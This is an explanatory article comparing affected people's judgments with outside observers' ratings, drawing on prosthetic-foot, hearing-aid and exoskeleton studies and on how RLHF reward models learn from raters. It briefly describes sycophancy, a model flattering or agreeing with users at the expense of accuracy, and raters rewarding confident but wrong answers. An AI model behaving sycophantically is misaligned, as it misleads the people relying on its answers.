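# When an AI should trust the person it acts on over outside raters

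## What separates the judgment of the person affected from that of an observer?

Engineers train many AI systems on human judgments. They show people what the system did, ask them to rate it, and adjust the system to get better ratings. The raters can be the people the system acts on, such as the wearer of a robotic leg or someone asking a chatbot for advice, or observers who watch a video or read a transcript. These two groups often disagree, and the engineers then have to decide whose ratings to use.

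A person who has lost a leg below the knee walks on an artificial foot whose stiffness an experimenter can change. The walker would like it softer, but a prosthetist, a specialist who fits such devices, is watching and would like it stiffer. Shepherd and Rouse (2020) set up this situation in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* and had everyone answer silently so that nobody could influence anyone else. They did not say who was right, because nothing in the experiment established a true best stiffness. If the foot adjusted itself and needed a signal to learn from, which answer should it use?

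The walker is the *affected person*, the one who directly experiences what the device or AI does, and gives a first-person rating of the walk. That rating reflects *felt experience*, which includes comfort, effort and trust that the foot will hold. The prosthetist, a *detached observer*, judges the same behaviour without experiencing it and so gives a third-party rating. A *measured outcome* is a result that someone records without asking for an opinion, such as walking speed or the energy the body burns.

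In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) found no significant correlation between the stiffness that wearers preferred and their metabolic rate, so measuring their energy use would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which evidence counts when a company wants to sell a drug. Its *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* has separate names for reports by patients, clinicians, and lay observers such as parents, and for performance on a standard task such as a timed 25-foot walk. Only the patient can report pain or nausea. A parent can report evidence of pain, such as a child's wince.

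### Four things a rating can be about

When a walker says "Softer, please," it is unclear what question they are answering. They may be describing how the last few steps felt. They may be stating what they want, which is different because someone might put up with a harsher foot to walk faster. They may be reporting something that happened, such as the foot slapping the ground. Or they may be guessing at later effects, since a badly chosen foot can contribute to back pain over the years.

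| What the rating is about | Artificial foot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How it felt | Did the heel strike jar? | Did the user feel understood? |
| What the person wants | Softer or stiffer? | A blunt reply or a gentle one? |
| What happened | Did the foot slap the ground? | Was the answer correct? |
| What follows later | Does the wearer's back hurt in five years? | Did the advice turn out well? |

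Rating forms seldom make clear which of these four they measure, and a thumbs-up could mean any of them. In the disagreement over the foot, if the walker is reporting comfort and the prosthetist is predicting back trouble, both can be right, and an average of their answers would measure neither. One wearer in Shepherd and Rouse's experiment moved much closer to the prosthetist's choice once the two could talk, without changing their mind about how the foot felt. The wearer later explained that the prosthetist possibly knew what was best in the long term.

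*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sorts measures of a conversation with a language model by who is judging, whether they judge the process or the final product, and whether they judge quality or preference, since a reader can think a story is good and still not like it. In the paper's crossword experiment, users rated one model well above the others for helpfulness, although it significantly raised the accuracy of their answers on only one puzzle in five. A system that learned from those ratings would have learned something about how helpful the model felt to users, but little about how to help them solve crosswords.

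### Consistency and correctness

The two main terms for comparing judges are *reliability* and *validity*. Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same answer about the same thing. Validity is how well the judgment reflects what the person asking wants to measure.

Ann and Ben each judge ten pairs of chatbot answers, with one correct answer and one wrong answer in each pair. Ann always picks the longer answer, and she makes the same ten choices when she sees the pairs again a week later. The longer answer happens to be correct in five pairs, so she does no better than chance. Ben checks the facts, a little carelessly. He gets eight right, and a week later he reverses two of his choices. Ann's judgments are perfectly reliable but have no validity as a test of correctness, so Ben's are far more useful despite being less reliable. An engineer who screened raters only for consistency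 would choose Ann over Ben.

Researchers usually report a score instead of a story like this one, and the score needs careful interpretation. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) asked strangers to score chatbot conversations that the participants had already scored. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.32. Squaring that gives about 0.10, so the strangers' scores could account for roughly a tenth of the variation in the participants' own. A consistent gap between two raters doesn't lower their correlation. If a prosthetist always asked for a foot exactly 20% stiffer than the wearer's choice, their choices would correlate perfectly but never match.

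Percentage agreement has a different flaw, which is that guesses match too. The usual repair is a chance-corrected score such as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labellers who chose between two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so their agreement was (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44, or 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This correction can change how studies compare. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports about 63% agreement between its researchers and its paid workers on choices between two replies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports 46% agreement between its researchers and its hired labellers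 on summaries, where random choice would give 25%. After correction, agreement is 0.26 in the 2022 paper and 0.28 in the 2019 paper.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to graded scales, where ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Zero again means agreement no better than chance. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, the strangers' alphas ranged from 0.05 for the chatbot's politeness to 0.11 for the conversation overall. Such low values may mean that the raters were careless, the question was vague, or people differ about what counts as polite.

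None of these scores measures validity. When the summarisation researchers took the majority verdict of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, because pooling cancels scattered errors. Pooling doesn't correct an error that all the labellers share. If ten observers watch the same walk, a researcher can compute how well they agree. But only one person felt the walk, so the researcher can test that person's reliability only by asking again.

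### From a choice to a trained model

Language models learn such judgments mainly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. A model that already follows instructions writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Engineers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to fit a *reward model*, usually a second language model that outputs a number for any response. The first model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

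The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Say response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 raters will choose A. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and 88 in 100 choosing A when the gap is 2. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so the score has no natural zero. A higher score shows only that raters would tend to pick one response over another. It can't show that the response is good because, as Lambert points out, every response on offer may be wrong.

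Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If a rater picks A in the example, the scores move slightly further apart, but if the rater picks B, to which the model gave a low probability, they move closer together by about 2.7 times as much. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the gap settles at the logarithm of 73/27, which is very close to 1. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that established the recipe, describes the gap as the log odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other.

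The last step can greatly amplify a majority preference. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a confident answer and 40 prefer a cautious one, so that the reward gap is log(60/40), about 0.41. OpenAI's recipe subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from where it started, with a weight that the engineers choose. Suppose the weight is 0.1 and the starting model gives only these two answers, equally often. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of the confident answer become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives that answer 98% of the time. If the 40 were the people who would have to act on the answer, they would get the one they prefer only about 2% of the time.

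A reward model depends on who the raters were and what they based their choices on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward as standing for whatever aspects of a response the annotator happens to use, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model fitted to observers' choices predicts what observers would choose, and nothing in the formula corrects for the difference between an observer and a user.

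RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it between training on worked examples and a newer method in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. The newer method trains on a measured outcome and so needs no rater, but the problem of whom to trust remains wherever no such check exists.

### Where the raters stand

"Human feedback" covers people in quite different positions, and some of the feedback no longer comes from humans.

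| Rater | Took part in the interaction? | Lives with the result? | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who clicks thumbs-up | Yes | Yes | Usually lay |
| Paid worker who chats, then rates | Yes | Rarely | Usually lay |
| Paid worker who reads someone else's prompt or chat | No | No | Usually lay, with instructions |
| Specialist | Sometimes | Rarely | Expert |
| AI judge | No | No | Depends on the task |

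The user is the clearest case of an affected person, and companies train models on users' ratings. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal.

The paid worker who chats with a model is harder to classify as either the person affected or an observer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, workers wrote to the model about whatever they liked, saw two replies at each turn, and continued with the one they chose. They took part in the conversation, but most did not need the help they asked for. Anthropic did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies containing web links that a user who needed the page would have clicked and found broken.

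For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted. The paper acknowledges that their inferences could differ from what the user intended. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but they could have shared the same misreading. Outside raters may still have an advantage. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies, since this could encourage *sycophancy*, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

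An AI judge is a detached observer by construction. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. In that respect, the AI judge is somewhat like Ann, discussed above.

The table needs separate columns for position and expertise because the two can vary independently. A prosthetist watching from the bench is a detached expert. The expert testers at OpenAI who spend hours talking to a new model before its release are taking part in the interaction they judge. Studies often change both position and expertise at once. Shepherd and Rouse compared only two groups, prosthesis wearers and certified prosthetists. The wearers walked on the foot while the prosthetists watched, but the prosthetists also had professional training that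 the wearers lacked, and the wearers had had about half an hour's practice on the foot. A gap between the groups' judgments could come from any of these differences. Separating the effect of position from that of expertise would take a prosthetist who wears a prosthesis and a layperson who watches from the bench.

Svikhnushina and Pu's comparison controls better for expertise. Both groups were online workers, recruited to similar criteria and answering the same questions about the same conversations, so expertise is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The comparison's weakness is that the people who chatted were acting out an emotional situation the researchers had assigned to them, rather than discussing trouble of their own.

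## Who is more consistent, the wearer of a prosthesis or the expert watching?

There is no known best stiffness for a prosthetic foot to check answers against, so Shepherd and Rouse asked seven wearers and seven certified prosthetists the same question many times and measured how often their answers changed. They suggested that when wearers and prosthetists disagree, the repeatability of their preferences might indicate whose idea of a good foot is more valid.

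### Thirty-nine short walks

The experimental foot contained a small motor that changed the stiffness of the ankle between walks. The motor moved in several short bursts so nobody could guess the size or direction of a change from the sound. Each wearer first practised at a range of settings and named a rough favourite. The researchers then set up 13 stiffness levels, from 66% to 150% of that favourite, about 7% apart.

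On each trial the wearer walked down a 10-metre walkway and back, which took about 15 seconds, while two to four prosthetists watched from the side. The wearer then pointed to an up arrow or a down arrow on a sheet that the prosthetists couldn't see, and each prosthetist drew an arrow on a score sheet. Every level was tested three times in random order, for 39 walks in all. The wearers did another 14 to 23 walks close to their favourite setting, without the prosthetists, to give a better estimate of their consistency.

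This is a *forced-choice* method, because "about right" is not one of the answers. Someone who can't tell whether the foot is too stiff has to guess, and over many trials the guesses split about evenly between the two arrows. So the researchers can see how uncertain a person is from how the answers split, without asking how sure the person feels.

When the foot is far too soft, nearly every answer is "stiffer", and when it is far too stiff, nearly every answer is "softer". In between, the answers are mixed. Shepherd and Rouse fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's answers:

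P(asks for softer) = Φ((s − p) / σ)

Here s is the stiffness of the foot on that walk, p is the person's preferred stiffness, and σ describes how wide the zone of mixed answers is. The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. When s equals p, the formula gives 50%, so the preferred stiffness is the one at which the person asks for "softer" half the time. Dividing σ by p gives the *coefficient of variation*, or CV, which is lower for more consistent judges and allows comparison between people who prefer different stiffnesses. Someone with a CV of 10% who tries a foot 10% too stiff will ask for a softer one 84% of the time.

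The wearers' average CV was 5.6% and the prosthetists' was 23%. If a foot is 10% stiffer than each of them prefers, the formula predicts that the wearer will ask for a softer one about 96 times in 100 and the prosthetist about 67 times. Guessing would give 50. One common commercial foot comes in stiffness categories about 11% apart. The average wearer could reliably tell when a foot was one category off, but the average prosthetist often could not.

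The researchers left out two sets of answers. One wearer was so consistent that the 7% steps were too coarse to measure the CV. One prosthetist's answers about one wearer ran in the reverse of the expected direction, so no sensible curve would fit them. Both omissions probably made the gap in consistency between wearers and prosthetists look smaller than it was.

The prosthetists also had less practice with this foot, and several remarked that some wearers hid the changes in stiffness by using their knees differently. All the wearers were highly active walkers, who may be better at hiding such changes than most people with an amputation. The CV of 23% therefore partly reflects how little of a change in stiffness is visible in 15 seconds of walking, and not only the prosthetists' judgment. The prosthetists varied widely in consistency, and all seven worked at the same hospital.

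### Separate choices and joint ones

On average, the prosthetists preferred a foot 26% stiffer than the wearers did, but the gap varied widely between patients. It was 40% to 50% for two wearers, while two others nearly agreed with the prosthetists. An engineer therefore couldn't get each wearer's preference by reducing the prosthetist's choice by a fixed percentage.

One explanation comes from the prosthetists' written comments, in which they complained more often about signs of a foot that was too soft, such as the foot slapping the ground or the body dropping forward at the end of a step. These signs may be easier to see than signs of a foot that was too stiff. Shepherd and Rouse also suggest that the prosthetists may have thought a soft foot more harmful and erred on the stiff side. The wearers may have wanted a softer ankle because it reduced the jolt at heel strike, which an observer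 can't feel.

In the second part of the experiment, a wearer and a prosthetist talked and agreed on a stiffness, as they would in a clinic. In five of the six pairs with complete data, the agreed stiffness lay between their separate choices but wasn't consistently closer to either. One wearer deferred to the prosthetist's view of the long term. That wearer had been highly consistent when answering alone, and was one of the two with the largest disagreements. In another session, the prosthetist left most of the decisions to the wearer because the changes were too small to see. A device that learned only from the agreed settings would treat both results as shared preferences, although in each case one person had mostly followed the other.

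### How small a change can a wearer feel?

Wearers judge the angle of a prosthetic ankle finely, as they do its stiffness. Shepherd, Simon and colleagues (2021) tested this with a similar method in *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*. Seven wearers each made 35 walks on level ground and said whether they wanted the toes higher or lower. After the first 14 walks, an algorithm chose angles close to each person's apparent preference, where the answers are most informative. When the ankle was 1.5 degrees away from their preference, which is about the change a prosthetist makes with half a turn of a screw, the wearers asked for a change in the right direction 84% of the time.

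The wearers were nearly as consistent on a ramp, but they didn't agree with one another. Going uphill, one wanted the toes 2.9 degrees higher than for level walking, and another wanted them 15.7 degrees higher. If a manufacturer set every ankle to the average, some wearers would get a different angle from the one they could reliably have asked for.

These answers were hard to get, however. The researchers had to exclude an eighth recruit who couldn't give usable preferences, and another participant kept forgetting which direction was which. Shepherd and colleagues doubted that clinics could use this method for ankle angle, and thought it might work better to let patients compare two settings or turn a dial themselves.

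A person can reliably pick out a favourite setting and still be almost as happy with the one next to it. Changing the ankle angle on a ramp cut the peak pressure on parts of the remaining leg by 40% to 50%, yet the wearers' comfort scores changed only mildly. The prosthetists in the stiffness experiment likewise wrote that a wide range of settings looked good. An algorithm that learned only from "stiffer" and "softer" could therefore spend a long time refining a setting when the wearer would barely notice the improvement.

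People might also give consistent answers because they remember what they chose before. Alili, Nalam and colleagues (2023) tested this on a robotic knee in *A Novel Framework to Facilitate User Preferred Tuning*. Users chose how they wanted the knee to move, and a learning algorithm adjusted 12 control parameters to produce that movement. The users then walked with several settings without knowing which was which. They accurately and consistently picked out their own, although the researchers found no clear difference between the chosen settings and standard ones in a preliminary check of how the users walked.

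### Hearing aids as a larger test

The prosthesis experiments involved a handful of people, and nobody tracked how they fared at home. Researchers have run larger trials with hearing aids, randomly assigning people either to set up their own aid or to have an audiologist do it. These trials test whether wearers end up worse off when they take over the audiologist's job, but they don't compare how consistent the two are.

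People appear to be less consistent about sound than about the stiffness of a foot. In *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition*, listeners set their own amplification twice in one session, and their second setting differed from their first by an average of 5.4 decibels at low pitches and 5.9 at high pitches. Six decibels is about a doubling of sound pressure. Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021), in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, describe an earlier finding that listeners hearing short sentences gave consistent preferences only when the changes in amplification were much larger than those audiologists usually make. Whether the wearer is more consistent than the expert therefore depends on the device.

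In *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid* (2023), De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues gave 64 adults in South Africa the same model of hearing aid. Half set it up with a phone app, which tested their hearing through the aid and calculated the settings. Audiologists fitted the other half and checked the sound level inside the ear. Nobody could change the settings for the first two weeks. After that, both groups could ask for adjustments, and the trial ran for another four weeks.

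The main measure was a questionnaire about everyday listening, where a higher score meant more benefit from the aid. After two weeks, the self-fitted group scored 28.1 and the audiologist-fitted group 17.8. By six weeks the scores were 30.1 and 21.4, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers found no meaningful difference at either point on two tests of understanding speech in noise.

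The proportion of people who improved by more than the measurement error favoured different groups on different measures. On the questionnaire, 28 of the 32 self-fitters did so, against 21 of the 32 people fitted by audiologists. On one of the speech tests, 14 self-fitters and 20 of the others did. With groups this small, chance could explain either gap, but a company that collected only the questionnaires would have seen only the result that favoured self-fitting. MedTech Dive reported that the parent company of the aid's maker funded the trial, so the maker had an interest in the outcome.

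The same team followed up 44 of the 64 people after about eight months. *Long-term outcomes of self-fit vs audiologist-fit hearing aids* (De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups' questionnaire scores differed by only 0.02 points. But nearly a third of the original participants had dropped out, and the follow-up relied on questionnaires alone.

This trial is weak evidence on whether wearers know which sound is best for them, because an algorithm chose the initial settings from a hearing test. A larger American trial, *P-CHAT OTC Trial* (Humes, Dhar and colleagues, 2025), relied more directly on wearers' own judgment. It assigned 584 older adults to an audiologist or to one of two self-fitting methods. According to Northwestern University, which ran the trial, the self-fitters listened to speech, music and everyday sounds in four preset programs and picked the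 one that sounded best. After six months, the average benefit was 15.5 points with an audiologist and 16.3 and 15.3 points with the two self-fitting methods. Neither self-fitting method was worse than the audiologists by the trial's standard.

The participants in both trials knew who had set up their aid, and people may rate their own work generously. An earlier trial, which 154 people completed, addressed this with double blinding and a placebo aid. *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes* (Humes, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes that trial, which compared audiologists' fittings with aids that people chose for themselves. According to De Sousa and colleagues, the two groups reported equivalent benefit, with a slight lead for the audiologists that was not statistically significant.

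The strongest evidence for the expert comes from Wu, Stangl and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing Aid Service Models, Technology, and Patient Outcomes*. They sent each participant about 35 short surveys by phone over a week of ordinary life, rather than relying on participants' memory afterward. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with a full audiologist fitting averaged 4.16 and people who chose their own preset averaged 3.85. Based on an earlier trial, the researchers estimated that a gap of about 0.3 was large enough that most patients would prefer the audiologist's fitting if they tried both. People in the audiologist group were also more satisfied and more likely to wear their aids all the time. The two groups did not differ significantly on a laboratory test of speech in noise.

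A third group in this trial comes closer to comparing the wearer and the expert as judges. Audiologists tested these people's hearing and then chose from the same four presets the self-fitters had. The average score was 3.83, almost the same as the self-fitters' score. The experts did better only when they could program the aid freely, measure its output in the ear and offer fuller counselling and follow-up. Their better tools and extra time may therefore explain more of the result than better judgment about which sound suits someone. This advantage also showed up in the wearers' own ratings, so one can trust an expert to set a device and still trust the wearer to say how well it works.

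Albazee, Alismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids*, reviewed seven trials with 1,092 participants. The pooled difference in reported benefit was almost zero, at 0.01 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from 0.44 in favour of one approach to 0.46 in favour of the other. The difference in speech understanding was also unclear. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and warned that the result does not prove the two approaches are equivalent. The trials covered only mild to moderate hearing loss, and most lasted a few weeks.

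### Does consistency make a judge correct?

Shepherd and Rouse are only partly right to suggest that repeatability might indicate validity. Frequent reversals limit how good a single judgment can be, but a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong, as Ann was about the chatbot answers.

Suppose the prosthetists' average choice in the stiffness experiment is 100 units, and that this is the best stiffness for a typical wearer. The wearer prefers about 79 units, which is about 21 too low every time. A prosthetist with a CV of 23% is right on average but typically misses by about 23 units on a single look, so after one look the two do about equally badly. After many looks, the prosthetist's errors mostly cancel out, while the wearer is still 21 units too low. If the wearer's choice is the best one instead, the wearer is both more accurate and more consistent. Weighting the two judges by consistency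 would favour the wearer in both cases, including the first, where the wearer is wrong.

A wearer can be consistently wrong because he is used to a particular setting. *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* (Reznick, Best and Gregg, 2025) describes a man with an above-knee amputation who had already walked on a powered leg with its standard settings. He and his prosthetist tuned it together, raising the requested push from the ankle by 50% among other changes, and both were happy with the result. But when he later compared the two walking settings without knowing which was which, he preferred the old one. Reznick and colleagues attribute this largely to his long experience with the standard settings and too little time with the new ones. He preferred the tuned setting for standing up from a chair. This is one patient, and the new walking setting may simply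 have been worse.

People also judge a setting against whatever else they have felt. Yuan, Bai and colleagues, in *Understanding the Preferences for Lower-Limb Prosthesis*, asked two able-bodied students to think aloud while they tuned a robotic knee. Both compared each setting with their intact leg and with the settings they had just tried. When one stopped, she admitted that she was tired and would have tried every option if she had to wear the leg daily. The final setting therefore depends partly on where the person started and when they gave up. An amputee who advised the researchers said that he usually didn't use his intact leg as a reference, so the students' habits may not carry over to patients.

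In *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, users generally chose less amplification than the clinical target, particularly at high pitches, and their settings stayed stable over time. An audiologist could see this as a consistent mistake by people who never gave themselves time to get used to a fuller sound. Yet the self-fitting aid in De Sousa and colleagues' 2023 trial also amplified high pitches less than the target, and its users understood speech in noise about as well, on average, as people with audiologist-fitted aids. The clinical target may therefore be wrong, at least for some people.

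A prosthetist's best reason for overruling a wearer is a harm that the wearer can't feel yet. A foot that's too soft can give way under the front of the step and make the thigh muscles work harder, and over the years an uneven walk can contribute to back pain and loss of bone density. The wearer who deferred was relying on this kind of knowledge. But the experiment didn't test whether the prosthetists' stiffer choices would prevent such harm, and earlier attempts to find a measurable sign of the right stiffness gave contradictory advice.

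Prosthetists may also have few chances to learn from their choices. Those in the experiment reported that they used one of their three favourite models for 81% of fittings, and that when a patient was due for a new foot, they tried only one 84% of the time. They would rarely see how the same person did on a different stiffness. They may have learned from experience what a good walk looks like, but not which of two acceptable feet leads to fewer problems ten years later.

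A fair test would need to last much longer than an afternoon, since people change how they walk over several weeks as they adapt to a new foot. The prosthetist in Reznick and colleagues' case study said he would normally send the patient home with the new settings and tune them again a few weeks later. The experimental leg wasn't suitable for home use, so the patient never had the chance to get used to them.

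## Does the setting that feels best also work best?

A wearer who picks the same setting every time may still be picking one that makes walking harder or less steady, so researchers have to measure the walking as well as ask the wearer about it. In *human-in-the-loop optimisation*, a computer tries a setting on the person, records either a measurement of the walking or the wearer's preference, and uses it to choose the next setting. Using measurements can lead to a different setting than using preferences, even on the same device.

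### Tuning a device from the wearer's breath

The usual measured target is the energy the body uses in walking. The wearer walks in a mask that records how much oxygen they take in and how much carbon dioxide they breathe out. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, convert these readings into power per kilogram of body mass:

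P = (0.278 × oxygen + 0.075 × carbon dioxide) / body mass

When the gases are measured in millilitres per minute, P is in watts per kilogram. A 70-kilogram walker who takes in 1,000 millilitres of oxygen a minute and breathes out 850 millilitres of carbon dioxide uses about 4.9 watts per kilogram.

Breathing lags behind effort, so the mask doesn't show the effect of a new setting straight away. Clites and colleagues modelled the lag like this:

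rate of change of the reading = (true energy use − reading) / τ

They set τ at 42 seconds, an average from earlier work. With that value, the reading reflects about 76% of a change after one minute and 99% after three. Researchers can therefore fit a curve to the first few minutes and estimate where the reading will settle. In an earlier exoskeleton experiment that Clites and colleagues cite, three-minute estimates typically differed from full six-minute measurements by about 2%. Even with this shortcut, testing 20 settings takes an hour of walking.

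The computer therefore has to choose its trials carefully, and a common method is *Bayesian optimisation*. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For every setting, including those nobody has tried, the model gives a prediction and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The computer then tries the setting with the highest value of

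prediction + β × uncertainty

where β controls how adventurous the search is. Say the model predicts a 10% energy saving, give or take 1%, close to settings the wearer has already tried, and an 8% saving, give or take 4%, in a region they haven't. With β at 1, the scores are 11 and 12, so the computer tries the unexplored region. If the result is poor, both the prediction and the uncertainty there fall, and the search moves elsewhere.

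### Tuning a device from the wearer's choices

When a device does all the walking, measuring energy use doesn't help find the walk its user prefers. Atalante is an exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn around the legs, that can walk for people who can't move their own legs. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, recorded the energy use of people walking in it and could not tell from the data which walk each person preferred. They wrote an algorithm, CoSpar, that learns from users' choices instead.

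Three able-bodied volunteers tried step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each walk, the volunteer compared it with the previous one and could ask for a longer or shorter step. The researchers limited each comparison to two walks because people had trouble remembering more.

CoSpar treats each step length as having a hidden *utility*, a number for how much the person likes it. The person's impression of any one walk is that number plus some random noise, which gives

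P(A preferred to B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (√2 × σ))

Here u_A and u_B are the two utilities, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ is the same bell-curve function that Shepherd and Rouse fitted to answers about stiffness. The person picks the better walk 76% of the time if the utilities differ by σ, and 92% of the time if they differ by 2σ. This formula is close to the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models for chatbots, and some newer prosthesis systems use Bradley-Terry itself.

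A Gaussian process then links neighbouring settings. If someone prefers a 14-centimetre step to a 10-centimetre one, the estimate for 13 centimetres also rises, so one answer gives information about many settings. CoSpar chooses the next walk by drawing a utility curve at random from those that fit the answers so far and trying the step length at its peak. The possible curves differ widely at first, so the trials spread out, but they cluster later as most curves come to peak in nearly the same place.

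The experiment stopped after 20 walks. The volunteers then tried the step lengths the model rated highest and lowest, and one it rated average, without knowing which was which. All three volunteers ranked them in the order the model predicted.

Newer systems tune more settings with shorter trials. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025), eight people made 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds on each option. Liu and colleagues tuned six numbers that describe how a hip exoskeleton pushes and pulls through each step. Their five participants made 20 comparisons, and a session took about 21 minutes, including final checks. In those checks, they chose their tuned setting over a random one 91% of the time, and most of the exceptions came when the two settings were similar.

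Some systems also stop tuning automatically. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Taddei, Koppen and colleagues (2026) tuned a powered knee in two ways. One version stopped when the wearer had kept the same favourite for three rounds in a row. The other stopped when the model's best estimate had stayed within 10% of the same point for five rounds, because wearers usually can't feel smaller differences.

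One person with an above-knee amputation went through the second version three times and seemed to want something different each time. They preferred the knee to start bending at 53%, 60% and 43% of the step cycle, which covers most of the permitted range of 40% to 60%. But the knee's largest bend in the three resulting walks was similar, at 51, 55 and 54 degrees. Because different settings produced similar movements, comparing the settings alone would make the wearer look less consistent than they were. In nine checks against random settings, the wearer chose the tuned one six times. In two of the three misses, the random setting bent the knee by almost the same amount, but six out of nine is still not much better than guessing.

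These stopping rules detect when a preference has settled. They don't test whether the setting helps the person walk.

### Favourites that cost nothing

Clites and colleagues tested this for the stiffness of a prosthetic ankle. Seven wearers found their preferred stiffness by turning an unmarked dial. On another day they walked at that stiffness and at settings 15% and 30% above and below it, while the researchers measured energy use and 25 features of the walk.

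Energy use did not change measurably across the whole range of settings, so the lack of a link between preference and energy use doesn't mean the wearers gave up efficiency for comfort. A computer tuning this foot from measurements of the wearer's breath would mostly have been responding to noise.

Only one of the 25 features was at its best near the favourite stiffness. While the foot was on the ground, the prosthetic ankle's angle matched the other ankle's most closely at a stiffness about 7% away from the favourite. This pattern disappeared when the researchers scaled stiffness by body weight instead, although prosthetists commonly use weight to choose a foot. The wearers also walked more slowly when the foot was softer than they liked.

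An uneven walk is linked to knee arthritis, so a preference for ankles that move symmetrically could benefit the wearer in the long run. But the evidence for this is thin. The symmetry finding was one positive result among 25 features tested in seven people, the hip and knee showed no such pattern, and Clites and colleagues left long-term health to later studies.

Preference and efficiency have gone together in exoskeletons too. Liu and colleagues' participants used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy with their preferred settings than when they walked without the device. Only two or three people took part in those tests, and nobody compared the preferred settings with settings tuned for energy, which might have saved more. In Ramella and colleagues' experiment, people favoured assistance timed to their own movement, so the motors wasted less power working against the leg.

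### Where patients, clinicians and force plates disagree

The results were less reassuring for people recovering from a stroke. In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe, Chappell and colleagues worked with nine people who had weakness on one side of the body. A device stimulated the calf muscle of the weak leg with an electric current to help that leg push off the ground. The researchers varied when the current started and how strong it was, which gave 25 settings.

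Each patient tried 25 settings on a treadmill, walking for 30 seconds with each one and then for 30 seconds without stimulation. After each new setting, they answered three questions comparing it with the previous one: which felt safer, which was more comfortable and which gave more assistance. Cameras tracked their movement, and plates under the treadmill measured the force of each step.

Afterwards, 36 clinicians watched videos of the same walks side by side and answered the same questions. Most judged more than one patient, which produced 96 sets of answers. The researchers dropped sets that showed signs of bias, such as always favouring the option that came first.

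Choe and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian process to each person's answers and to each gait measure, and worked out which setting would maximise each one. One measure was *propulsive impulse*, the total forward push from the weak leg during a step. An increase of 0.068 newton-seconds per kilogram would speed the body up by about 7 centimetres per second. Another was the ratio of the weak foot's time on the ground to its time in the air, which they wanted to raise. The table gives the median predicted change from walking without stimulation.

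| Setting chosen to maximise | Change in forward push (N·s/kg) | Change in ground-to-air time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The gait measure itself | +0.068 | +0.201 |
| The patient's preference | −0.030 | +0.031 |
| The clinician's preference | 0.000 | +0.057 |

The preferences in the table come from patients' answers about assistance, the question closest to what the force plates recorded. Even so, the setting that patients thought helped them most was predicted to give the typical patient slightly less push than no stimulation.

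Tuning for push had the opposite problem. Choe and colleagues scaled preferences so that 0 is a person's average across the settings and 1 is their favourite. The settings with the most push scored −0.114 with patients and −0.102 with clinicians, so on average both groups liked them slightly less than a setting picked at random.

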